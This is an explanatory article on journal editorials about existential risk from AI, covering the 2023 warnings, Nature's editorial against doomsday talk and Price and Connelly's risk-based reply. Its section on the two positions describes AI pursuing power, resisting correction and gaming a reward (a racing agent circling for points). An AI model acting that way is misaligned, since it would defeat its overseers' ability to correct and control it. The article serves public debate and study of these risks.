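# Scientific journals' editorials on existential risk from AI

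## Journal editorials and the extinction warnings of 2023

In the spring of 2023, prominent scientists in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems warned that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Editors of leading scientific journals have since taken public positions on whether it does, mainly in editorials, which present the views of a journal or its editors. Editors at Nature, the British weekly, disputed the warnings in June 2023. Editors at Science, its American counterpart, and at a number of medical and specialist journals have responded in other ways.

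### What counts as an editorial

Scientific journals mostly publish research papers, in which scientists report their own work. Other specialists review these papers before the editors accept them. Nature and Science also publish news, opinion, letters and editorials. People often say that a claim "appeared in Nature" without saying in which part, and the difference matters on a subject as contested as existential risk from AI.

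Nature's staff write its editorials without signing them. For a 2010 article in the magazine The Scientist, *Editorials*, Bob Grant asked several editors why they did or did not sign theirs. Philip Campbell, then Nature's editor-in-chief, replied that the journal had never signed an editorial in its 140-year history and that the pieces represent "the voice of the publication". At Science, by contrast, a staff editor (often the editor-in-chief) or an invited outsider signs each editorial. In 2010 its masthead carried a notice that everything in the journal reflects "the individual views of the authors" and not the official position of its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Read literally, this means an editorial represents only its author's views, but few readers will take it that way when the author is the editor-in-chief, who decides what the journal prints.

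Editors disagree about whether editorials should be signed. Caleb Alexander, a physician at the University of Chicago, told Grant that readers tend to give unsigned editorials undue authority. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, found that he could be more honest after he began to sign his. Ginny Barbour of PLoS Medicine, where the editors sign as a group, liked the "extra degree of weight" that a text gains from the journal's backing. The Lancet, which also kept its editorials anonymous, had just dismissed a senior editor after she complained that colleagues had substantially changed her unsigned editorial without her approval.

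*40 years of editorials* (Carvalho, Lima and Alves, 2024), an article in a Brazilian public-health journal, lists uses for editorials besides arguing a case, such as pointing readers to a paper in the same issue or telling authors what to submit. It also defends taking political positions in editorials, against the view that science is neutral and should stay out of politics.

Several other kinds of article are easy to mistake for the journal's own view. A comment is an opinion article by outside experts, usually commissioned by Nature's editors, and it often calls for political or ethical action. Science has a similar format, the Policy Forum, which runs to 2,000 or 3,000 words and draws on published work, according to Manusights, a firm that compares journals' requirements for authors. *Engaging policy in science writing* (Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, 2019) reviewed all 220 Policy Forum articles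 that Science printed from 2011 to 2015, checking whether each stated a proposal and identified the officials or bodies who would have to act on it. Letters are shorter. Science allows about 300 words, on something it has printed in the past three months. Nature prints its letters under the heading Correspondence, which its publisher's help page, *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?*, defines as letters to the editor.

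All of these are signed opinion pieces. Editors who print one think it is worth reading, but they don't necessarily agree with it. Nature could run a comment by someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and a month later an editorial against such talk, without contradicting itself. News features, by contrast, are journalism. Nature (2024) describes them in its guidelines for writers as stories of 1,600 to 3,200 words, often with a strong narrative and vivid characters. A feature about worried scientists is evidence that scientists worry, but it is little evidence of what the editors think.

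### Why editorials carry weight

Part of the answer is readership. Waaijer, van Bochove and van Eck (2011), in *On the map*, who used mapping software to chart the topics of editorials in Nature and Science, call the two the most read scientific journals. Science advertises the largest paid circulation of any peer-reviewed general-science journal. Policymakers are among the readers whom these journals want: Nature hopes for features that institute leaders and policymakers will quote in their debates. (That is an aim, of course, and not a measurement of who reads what.)

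An editorial also carries the journal's name, which the journal lends rarely. In March 2023, in the week the first AI warning was dated, Nature's editors wrote that they "use our voice sparingly" (The Washington Times, 2023). They were defending their 2020 decision to endorse Joe Biden for president of the United States, and an economist's experiment on the endorsement had come out that same week.

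The experiment is the best available evidence of what such an editorial can do. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden, and the other half read a notice about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement cut trust in Nature as an informed source by 0.85 of a standard deviation, a large effect. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for Nature's articles, and the endorsement lowered that share by 14.2 percentage points. Trump supporters' trust in scientists in general also fell, but by much less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed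 anyone's mind about either candidate.

So an editorial can reduce readers' trust in a journal without persuading them. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. An endorsement in a polarised election is about as divisive as an editorial can be, and the participants were members of the public, whereas the readers who matter most here are researchers. Zhang also cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. An editorial on AI risk seems closer to that kind of advocacy than to an election endorsement.

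### The warnings, March to June 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, followed with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The signatories also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm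 that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter calling for a pause in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Someone also shared the letter on social media too early, and the institute had to remove false names added by pranksters. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total on the institute's page later reached 31,810.

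Not everyone who signed the letter was endorsing the extinction hypothesis. The letter listed propaganda and job losses alongside the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and one footnote cited both Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of language models. Thirty-seven signatories later discussed their reasons in interviews and questionnaires. Many had neither expected nor advocated an actual pause, and many were not mainly concerned about existential risk, but they shared an alarm at the speed of deployment.

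At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, aged 75, announced that he was leaving Google. He had won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. Some press accounts said he had quit in order to attack the company. He denied this, writing that he had left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included his correction. His age was also a factor in his decision to leave.

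Hinton explained his worry in an interview for the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. Many copies of one digital model can run at the same time, and whatever one copy learns can be shared with the others at once, as if 10,000 people each knew whatever any of them had learned. He thought such systems might soon be more intelligent than people. His nightmare case was a "bad actor" who lets robots set their own sub-goals, one of which might be to get more power. Still, he did not back a pause, because he expected far more benefit than risk from AI in the shorter term and thought China would take the lead if the United States stopped.

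On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence extinction statement. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, a law or any particular policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a short preamble, in which the organisers explained that they kept the statement brief because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and they wanted to open up discussion.

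The statement's brevity also drew a wider group of signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter's list of prominent signatories includes none of these three executives. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023) reported that day in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed, and asked why people with such fears kept releasing the technology.

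The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of 7 June, had already announced a meeting on AI safety for that autumn. It referred to the experts' warning of the previous week. Ministers planned to bring together "key countries", technology companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks, including those from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. His government later announced, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, that the summit would take place at the wartime codebreaking centre on 1 and 2 November 2023.

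### The two positions

People who take existential risk seriously start from AI companies' stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. No known law of nature forbids it. An AI that can do AI research can help to build a better one, which can build a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good saw in 1965 that this might leave human intelligence far behind. The result would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. But developers do not know how to specify goals reliably. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), which sets out the argument while ranking other harms as more urgent, gives the example of an agent that was trained to collect points in a racing game and went round in circles doing so, never finishing the race. Almost any goal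 is easier to reach with more resources and more control over one's surroundings, and a system cannot reach any goal once it is switched off. A superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction and compete with people for resources, and it would probably win. There may be no second attempt, so the problem has to be solved before such a system is built. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the comparison with pandemics, which received little public attention before COVID-19.

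Some critics give priority to harms that AI already causes or is about to cause. Mittelstadt and Wachter's *No need to wait for the future* gives several examples: recruitment software can learn from past hiring to favour men for computing jobs, chatbots produce fluent falsehoods, and data centres use up water and power. It objects that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention" from these harms. Bender made this distraction claim more rudely on the day of the extinction statement, writing that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that a malicious or reckless person using AI is a more likely danger than a rogue machine, and will come sooner. Historically, they add, the greatest risks have come from the people who control a technology,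 and these include the executives who signed the statement, whose proposed rules would entrench their power. If the executives believe that their next models might kill everyone, the argument goes, they should shut down their data centres. If they believe the danger is further off, governments should first address the harms they can reduce today, and the institutions built to do so will also help against later dangers.

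The camps are closer than this suggests. The Future of Life Institute lists discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power as harms that deserve work, and denies that anyone must choose between addressing them and addressing extinction risk. Lazar and colleagues accept that extreme future risks belong in the conversation, so long as they do not dominate it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote in 2023 that AI was not on a path to surpass human intelligence, a forecast that has since become much harder to defend. The arguments about power and distraction do not depend on any such forecast. The distraction claim depends on whether ministers who spend time on extinction risk do less about problems such as biased hiring software.

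## Nature's June 2023 editorial against talk of AI doomsday

In the last week of June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, Nature's editors adopted the claim that talk of AI doomsday is a distraction. When they wrote about the same danger in 2016, they sided with the people warning of it.

### A mock award in 2016

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give a yearly Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. In January 2016, after a month-long public vote, ITIF (2016) named as winners "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had raised alarms about AI. Its president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. ITIF complained that such alarm distracted from the benefits of AI, and that panic could slow progress by discouraging public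 and private investment.

Nature replied at the end of April with an editorial headed "Anticipating artificial intelligence". *Artificial concerns?* (Symons, 2016), a short notice on a bioethics website, quoted the main passages. The editors thought the concerns were legitimate. Machines that outperform people across the board might improve themselves beyond human control, and their interests might not match ours. The editors called this an "extreme scenario, which cannot be discounted". Few people had foreseen that the internet would let intelligence and police agencies watch people en masse, and the editors feared that AI could make this surveillance more widespread and more powerful. They also worried that machines might replace people in repetitive but skilled work and cause permanent mass unemployment, with the worst of the inequality falling along lines of class, race and gender.

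So in 2016 the editors gave the loss-of-control scenario some standing, though little space. They already thought that it took up most of the public's attention. Their complaint against ITIF was that it had used the most extreme worry as an excuse to laugh at all the others. Seven years later they were still protecting the nearer concerns, but now against the people who warned of extinction. (Nobody need have changed their mind. The editorials are unsigned, and Magdalena Skipper had succeeded Philip Campbell as editor-in-chief in 2018.)

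The distraction claim had appeared in Nature as signed opinion before the 2023 editorial. In a comment for the journal in October 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo expressed the worry that misguided fears about AI might divert resources. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite this as an early form of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Crawford later co-founded the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI and whose director Nature's editors quoted in 2023. In 2019 a sister journal, Nature Machine Intelligence, ran an article in which Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh instead sought to bridge near-term and long-term concerns. In a passage quoted by Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*, they argued that decisions made now might heavily constrain the ones people face later.

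### The argument of 2023

The 2023 editorial is on pages 885 and 886 of volume 618. Its online headline is "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and its print headline is "It's time to talk about the known risks of AI". A person who expects AI to kill everyone could agree with the print headline, which is only a call to discuss known risks, while the online one is also a call to stop discussing doomsday. Scholars mostly know the editorial by its online headline. Price lists it that way, as do Hoes and Gilardi.

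The editors began by noting how odd it was for industry leaders to tell the public that their own product might be lethal. Tobacco and oil executives do not tend to do so, they wrote, yet hardly a week passed without someone in the AI industry doing it. They reviewed the events of that spring, from the pause letter to Britain's announcement of a summit. Then they compared the idea of human extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand", because it drew attention away from what they considered the real issue, the harm AI was already doing to society or might do later.

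The comparison is loaded because a magician misdirects the audience on purpose. Strictly speaking, the editors applied it to an idea and accused nobody of trickery, but Price understandably took it as a slur on the motives of the scientists who had spoken up. The charge fits Hinton badly, since he had just left Google to talk about the danger. It also fits Bengio and Russell badly, since they work at universities.

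The editors' main argument was that talk of AI doomsday does damage by encouraging governments to compete over the technology. If people describe AI as an all-powerful machine, they argued, governments will race to develop it so that they can benefit from it and control it. Technology companies would profit from this competition because it brings them investment and weakens the arguments for regulating them. The editors added that an arms race in AI-powered weapons was already under way and made catastrophic war more likely. They called this "doomsday, perhaps", though not the kind that the warnings were about.

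They also objected that the warnings let a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation about risk and regulation, while other communities had no part in it. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, told them that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

The editors thought people should be discussing AI systems that make biased decisions and eliminate jobs, and autocratic states that use facial recognition to track and oppress people. Opaque algorithms could also deny people welfare benefits, medical care or asylum, most often in marginalised communities. The editors wrote that debates on such matters were being "starved of oxygen". They named misinformation as one of the biggest worries about the newest systems, which make it easy to produce convincing fake text, photographs and video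 that could sway an election or leave people unable to trust anything.

Near the end, the editors write, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," which is the sentence critics quote most. The editors consider it constructive to discuss "actual risks" seriously and act to contain them.

The argument depends heavily on the word "actual", which the editors did not explain. They included harms that AI might cause in future, among them a war fought with AI weapons, so they cannot have meant only harms that have already happened, or meant to exclude catastrophe. They most likely meant that a risk is actual if people can already see its beginnings, as they can with weapons programmes and biased software. That rule would be reasonable for deciding what to regulate first, but it is less good for deciding what to talk about, because people would have to discuss some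 dangers before the first clear sign appears.

### The demands, and who else made them

Much of the rest of the editorial consists of recommendations. Technology companies should agree on industry standards, test their products rigorously before release, and give their data in full to independent regulators able to verify them, much as drug companies must submit clinical-trial data before a medicine goes on sale. The editors noted that OpenAI had described how it stress-tested GPT-4 but had not published the full details or the training data. Governments should create suitable legal frameworks and apply existing laws. The organisers of the British summit should invite a diverse list of guests, including researchers who study the harms of AI and people from the communities most exposed to them.

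The editors also wanted all researchers and institutions to follow the example of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In April its organisers had announced a code of ethics under which they expect authors to get approval from an ethics board for research on human participants. The editors wanted these boards to have the expertise to examine potentially risky AI research.

Much of this was already in the pause letter, whose signatories also wanted outside auditors, new regulators and liability for harm. The letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, had spelled out these ideas in *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023), a brief for policymakers dated 12 April. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists the brief's seven recommendations, including that governments regulate access to computing power, track leaks of AI models and develop standards for identifying AI-generated content.

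The auditors and national agencies in the Future of Life Institute's brief resemble the independent regulators Nature's editors had in mind, who could verify a company's data. The brief's standards for AI-generated content address the editors' worry about fakes. Bengio's remark in the brief would also have fit Nature's editorial. He asked for a slowdown so that people could improve how they audit large systems and "verify that they are safe for the public".

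The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the extinction statement, also recommended policies aimed at AI's present effects. In the one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, its staff picked out three proposals that other people had designed for those effects and that the staff believed would also help prevent larger dangers. One was a call for stronger legal liability for harms from general-purpose AI. It came from the AI Now Institute, whose director Nature quoted against statements like the one on extinction.

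The comparison with medicines also has supporters in both camps. In May 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, asked the US Senate to let independent scientists examine AI systems before wide release, which he called a "clinical trial-like safety evaluation". His statement, which TIME carried, also suggested an international research body for AI safety modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Later, Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* counted "even existential risks" among the dangers of AI and called for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The AI Now Institute has studied the same model, and its *Lessons from the FDA Model* explains that full data matter because the agency does its own analysis of what companies send it and sometimes reaches a different conclusion from theirs.

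The one real difference between medicines and AI systems is timing. A new medicine cannot hurt the public until people take it, so a check before sale comes early enough. People who fear a loss of control think that an AI system could become dangerous while its developers are still training or testing it. Safety testing before release would catch a faulty product, but it might come too late for such a system. This is a reason to regulate access to computing power, as the Future of Life Institute proposed and Nature's editors did not, because officials could then intervene before a large training run ends.

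Ethics review comes earlier, but the boards that the editors had in mind are poorly suited to this job. They protect people who take part in studies, and an engineer who trains a model on text from the web has no participants in the usual sense. Under US federal rules, such boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks, so a board that follows the rules can't object that a model might one day help somebody build a weapon. Boards would need new powers as well as new expertise to do this job.

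The remaining demand, about the guest list, is the one most typical of the present-harms camp. But both camps wanted influence over the summit. The Future of Life Institute addressed its own advice, *FLI Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, directly to Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

### Which claims have support

The editors were on firm ground with the harms themselves. Other researchers had documented most of them for years, and the Future of Life Institute does not deny that they matter. Whether the debates about them were short of oxygen is another question, and the editors gave no figures on attention, funding or legislation. (In later survey experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi did not find consistent evidence that headlines about existential risk made people care less about immediate harms.)

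The claim about investment has little support. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treated the editorial as a leading example of the distraction claim and examined each of its causal links. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral, but their reasoning is easy to check. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened researchers at about the same time.

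In 2016, ITIF had said that warnings about AI would frighten investors away, but Nature's editors now thought that warnings attracted them. Both effects are plausible, since a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is in a way advertising it, but a company whose product might end the world is also a risky investment. Determining which effect is larger would require data, and neither ITIF nor Nature offered any.

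The claim that extinction talk weakens the case for regulation is harder to believe, because so many of those warning of extinction were asking for regulation. Swoboda and colleagues argue that such talk strengthens the case by widening the range of harms a regulator would have to prevent. They also draw the opposite lesson from the tobacco and energy industries to the one Nature's editors drew. Executives in those industries have typically played down the risks of their products. If frightening the public were a good way to avoid regulation, one would expect tobacco companies to have tried it, but they never did.

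AI companies also disagreed about extinction risk, which suggests that talk of it did not serve the industry as a whole. Two weeks before the editorial came out, Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time…'*, reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the language-model company Cohere, regarded the subject as a distraction, as Nature's editors did. No leaders from Meta had signed the extinction statement, and Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, later said that current problems with AI deserved people's full attention.

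A critic could reply that Cohere and Meta were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and that only the leading companies stand to gain from talk of extinction, because strict rules would keep smaller rivals out. Lazar and colleagues had made a similar argument, but Nature's editors did not.

The two criticisms also conflict. Lazar says the warnings bring the wrong kind of regulation, whereas Nature's editors thought they weaken the arguments for regulating the industry at all.

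The complaint about executives is partly right. Sunak had received three AI chief executives in Downing Street, and few people who study biased welfare software get such invitations. But the editors, in their own words rather than Kak's, described letters "written by tech-industry leaders", which does not fit the two famous ones. Staff at a think tank wrote the pause letter in consultation with two professors, and a non-profit published the extinction statement. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) counted more than 100 AI professors among the statement's signatories. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) appeared that October, with co-authors including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Lan Xue, who works on the international governance of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. This is still an elite group that hardly speaks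 for people whom an algorithm has refused asylum, but it is not a group of company executives.

The largest gap is that the editors gave no probability of catastrophe and did not say how anyone might estimate one. Calling a warning fearmongering implies that the danger is unreal or much exaggerated, but the editors offered no reason to think so.

Nature's editors also did not answer the technical argument. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in five steps, from the difficulty of specifying a goal to the failure of people's attempts to regain control, and a critic could dispute any of them. The editors had published a short version of the argument in 2016, when they wrote about machines that improve themselves and have interests different from ours. In 2023 they neither repeated it nor explained what had changed.

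Malicious people could also cause a catastrophe without superintelligence by using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, a risk that the picture of an "all-powerful machine" leaves out. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and others easily turned a system for designing medicines into one that generated thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. Urbina's team had described the work in Nature Machine Intelligence, which has the same publisher as Nature, so the editors could easily have found it.

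The editors could have used critics' answers to the technical argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written in 2019 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was simple: "don't build one". In 2023 Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would want to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has said she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Swoboda and colleagues reply to Richards that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on the markets or talk people into supplying what it needs. They also observe that the pause letter was an attempt to follow Pinker's advice.

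In the editors' defence, a two-page editorial is too short to settle such a dispute, and they may not have meant to. One can argue that talk of extinction does harm however likely extinction is. But that argument depends entirely on the claims about what the talk causes, and the editors gave less evidence for those claims than for any others.

### Whom the editors consulted, and who was pleased

The editors attributed their view to "many AI researchers and ethicists to whom Nature has spoken", but named only Kak. They did not say how many others there were, what those people worked on, or whether they had also spoken to anyone who disagreed. This is normal for an editorial, though it matters more when the subject is who counts as an expert.

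Nature's editorial added the journal's reputation to a view that others had certainly expressed before. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter of Oxford had written about "sci-fi dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning of AI's present risks for years before Hinton spoke. In early June, the Columbia Journalism Review had repeated Emily Bender's joke that people should treat the AI companies as Scooby-Doo would and pull off the monster's mask.

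The AI Now Institute soon reproduced the two paragraphs about competition and executives on its website, including Kak's remark, with a link to the rest. Because the editors had quoted the institute's director, this is weak evidence of how researchers in general received the editorial. Others made the same case that summer, though not necessarily following Nature's lead. A week after the editorial, the Washington Post ran a long article on how elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse", and in August Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In the academic literature, however, the editorial has become a standard reference for the present-harms view, and Hoes and Gilardi cite it together with Hanna and Bender's article.

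People who worried about extinction were less happy with the editorial. On one of their discussion forums, a reader called the headline needlessly divisive. The reader feared that such coverage could make AI risk a partisan issue in the US Congress, which would badly damage the prospects for regulation. The reader thought the article was weak, but counted the passage on military competition among its strongest points, and wondered whether people worried about extinction should be helping ethics boards to recognise dangerous AI research. Others complained that the editors had appealed to authority instead of arguing. The economist Tyler Cowen told the same community that it had lost the debate among scientists, policymakers and diplomats, and advised its members to publish in peer-reviewed journals.

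Within a month, the academics Price and Connelly (2023) wrote a formal reply, *Nature and the Machines*. They objected that the editors had dismissed a possible catastrophe without weighing the consequences of being wrong, and urged the journal to reconsider.

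## The risk-management reply to Nature

In July 2023 the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly accused Nature's editors of an elementary mistake about risk. They argued that the editors could not know that AI wouldn't kill everyone, and that nobody should dismiss a disaster of that size without being very sure. They did not claim that such a disaster was likely.

The argument first appeared in the preprint *Nature and the Machines*, dated 22 July. On 3 October Nature published a joint letter from Price and Connelly, "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well". Later that month Price posted his own paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which reused the joint material with Connelly's permission, and a revised version came out in Royal Society Open Science the following May. Because the letter was signed opinion, Nature's editors gave their critics some space without giving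 up their own position. The tone hardened between the preprint, which called the editors' dismissal "inappropriate and irresponsible", and Price's paper, which called it "little short of reckless".

Price had been academic director of two Cambridge institutes, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Connelly was running the latter when they wrote the reply. But their argument does not depend on who makes it, and it draws mostly on examples from hospitals, courts and aircraft.

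### A low bar for big dangers

Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His title refers to this principle: a "big bang" means a "low bar" for taking the danger seriously. He thinks people forget the principle because it has no slogan, unlike "correlation is not causation", which every scientist and journalist can recite.

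Price borrows the reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compared two kinds of mistake. A false negative is dismissing a danger that turns out to be real, and a false positive is acting on one that isn't. Emergency room doctors test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home one patient with a failing heart is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is the mistake they most want to avoid. In each case, the heavier burden of proof falls on whoever risks the worse error. For extinction, the false negative is worse, so Price puts the burden on people who want to dismiss the danger, even if they are experts on AI.

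The investor Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who warn of the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks well-known opinions about AI risk into their premises, traces his view partly to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. His rule and Price's can both be right, because his is about what to believe and Price's is mainly about what to do. A homeowner who doubts that the house will ever burn down can still sensibly buy insurance. Price mixes the two when he advises scepticism towards experts who dismiss the danger. High stakes don't make a disaster any likelier, and a dismissive expert may well be right. But when the stakes are higher, the expert has to be surer before everyone else relies on that opinion.

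### Frozen seals

People who run aircraft or operating theatres have checklists, which their predecessors wrote after things went wrong. Nobody has a checklist for a new danger, so Price offers three rules of thumb. The first is to listen to the experts, as far as one can tell who they are. The second is to expect unwelcome news from them and not to doubt their expertise because of it. The third is to remember that other people, such as colleagues who resent the safety team's budget, may have interests at stake that give them a reason to disparage the experts.

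NASA and its contractor Thiokol broke all three rules in January 1986. Thiokol supplied rubber seals called O-rings for the space shuttle's booster rockets, and its engineers had worried for months that the seals might fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the shuttle Challenger was due to fly, freezing weather was forecast, and he and four colleagues argued for hours against launching. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. Then NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled" and another asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed in the cold, and all seven crew members died.

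Price admits that the comparison with AI is loose. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the superhuman systems that worry Hinton or Russell. NASA also had people whose job was to weigh such warnings, though they did it badly. AI had almost no such body in 2023, and Price concludes that the duty fell for the time being on other influential institutions, including Nature. The last difference favours his argument, since the stakes were eight billion lives with AI, compared with seven lives at NASA.

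Another weakness is hindsight, because people remember Boisjoly for being right and forget the engineers who objected to launches that then went well. The rule about experts is also much harder to apply to AI. As Swoboda and colleagues observe, Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun disagree so much about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides, but replies that the two possible errors are still not equally serious. If half the experts say 10% and half say zero, someone who trusts them equally should work with 5%, which is alarming.

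### How safe is safe enough

NASA's managers told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 times in all, and two flights ended in the loss of the crew, so the engineers were about right and the managers were wrong by a factor of roughly a thousand.

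For AI, Price wants something safer than either. His model is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

The comparison with flights is very crude, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a single flight. If developers trained a thousand powerful models in a year, and each carried a risk of 1 in 10 million, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000. The figure of 1 in 10 million is also generous by Price's own principle. One chance in 10 million of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), while the same chance of losing an airliner with 200 people on board amounts to 0.00002. That is presumably why he calls the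 figure an upper bound. The comparison is best read as showing how careful people already are when a few hundred lives are at stake.

### What a precaution is worth

Deciding that a danger deserves attention does not settle how much to spend on it. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and removes a share *r* of a risk, and that the risk has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. On average the precaution saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking if

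*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, a tenth of the figure that US agencies use for an American life, and future generations are valued at nothing, *L* is $8,000 trillion. The precaution is assumed to cost $10 billion.

| Probability of extinction (*p*) | Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Expected saving | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | $800 billion | Yes |
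| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | $8 billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $80 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $8 billion | No |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | $800 million | No |

The precaution is worth its cost whenever *p* × *r* is more than about 1 in 800,000. Because the two numbers are multiplied, making the precaution a hundred times less effective weakens the case as much as making extinction a hundred times less likely. Public argument about AI has been mostly about *p*. The last row uses Price's airline figure. At that level of risk, even a perfect precaution would not be worth $10 billion, though it would be worth several hundred million.

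In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out a fuller version. He values an American life at $10 million, leaves out future generations in his main case, and assumes that each extra dollar buys less safety than the last. He starts from a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade or so, and assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk and that a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year. That figure drops to 8.3% if the danger is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the danger. If the danger is a tenth as large, the best amount is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The average answer was 8.1% of national income, but a third of the runs gave zero.

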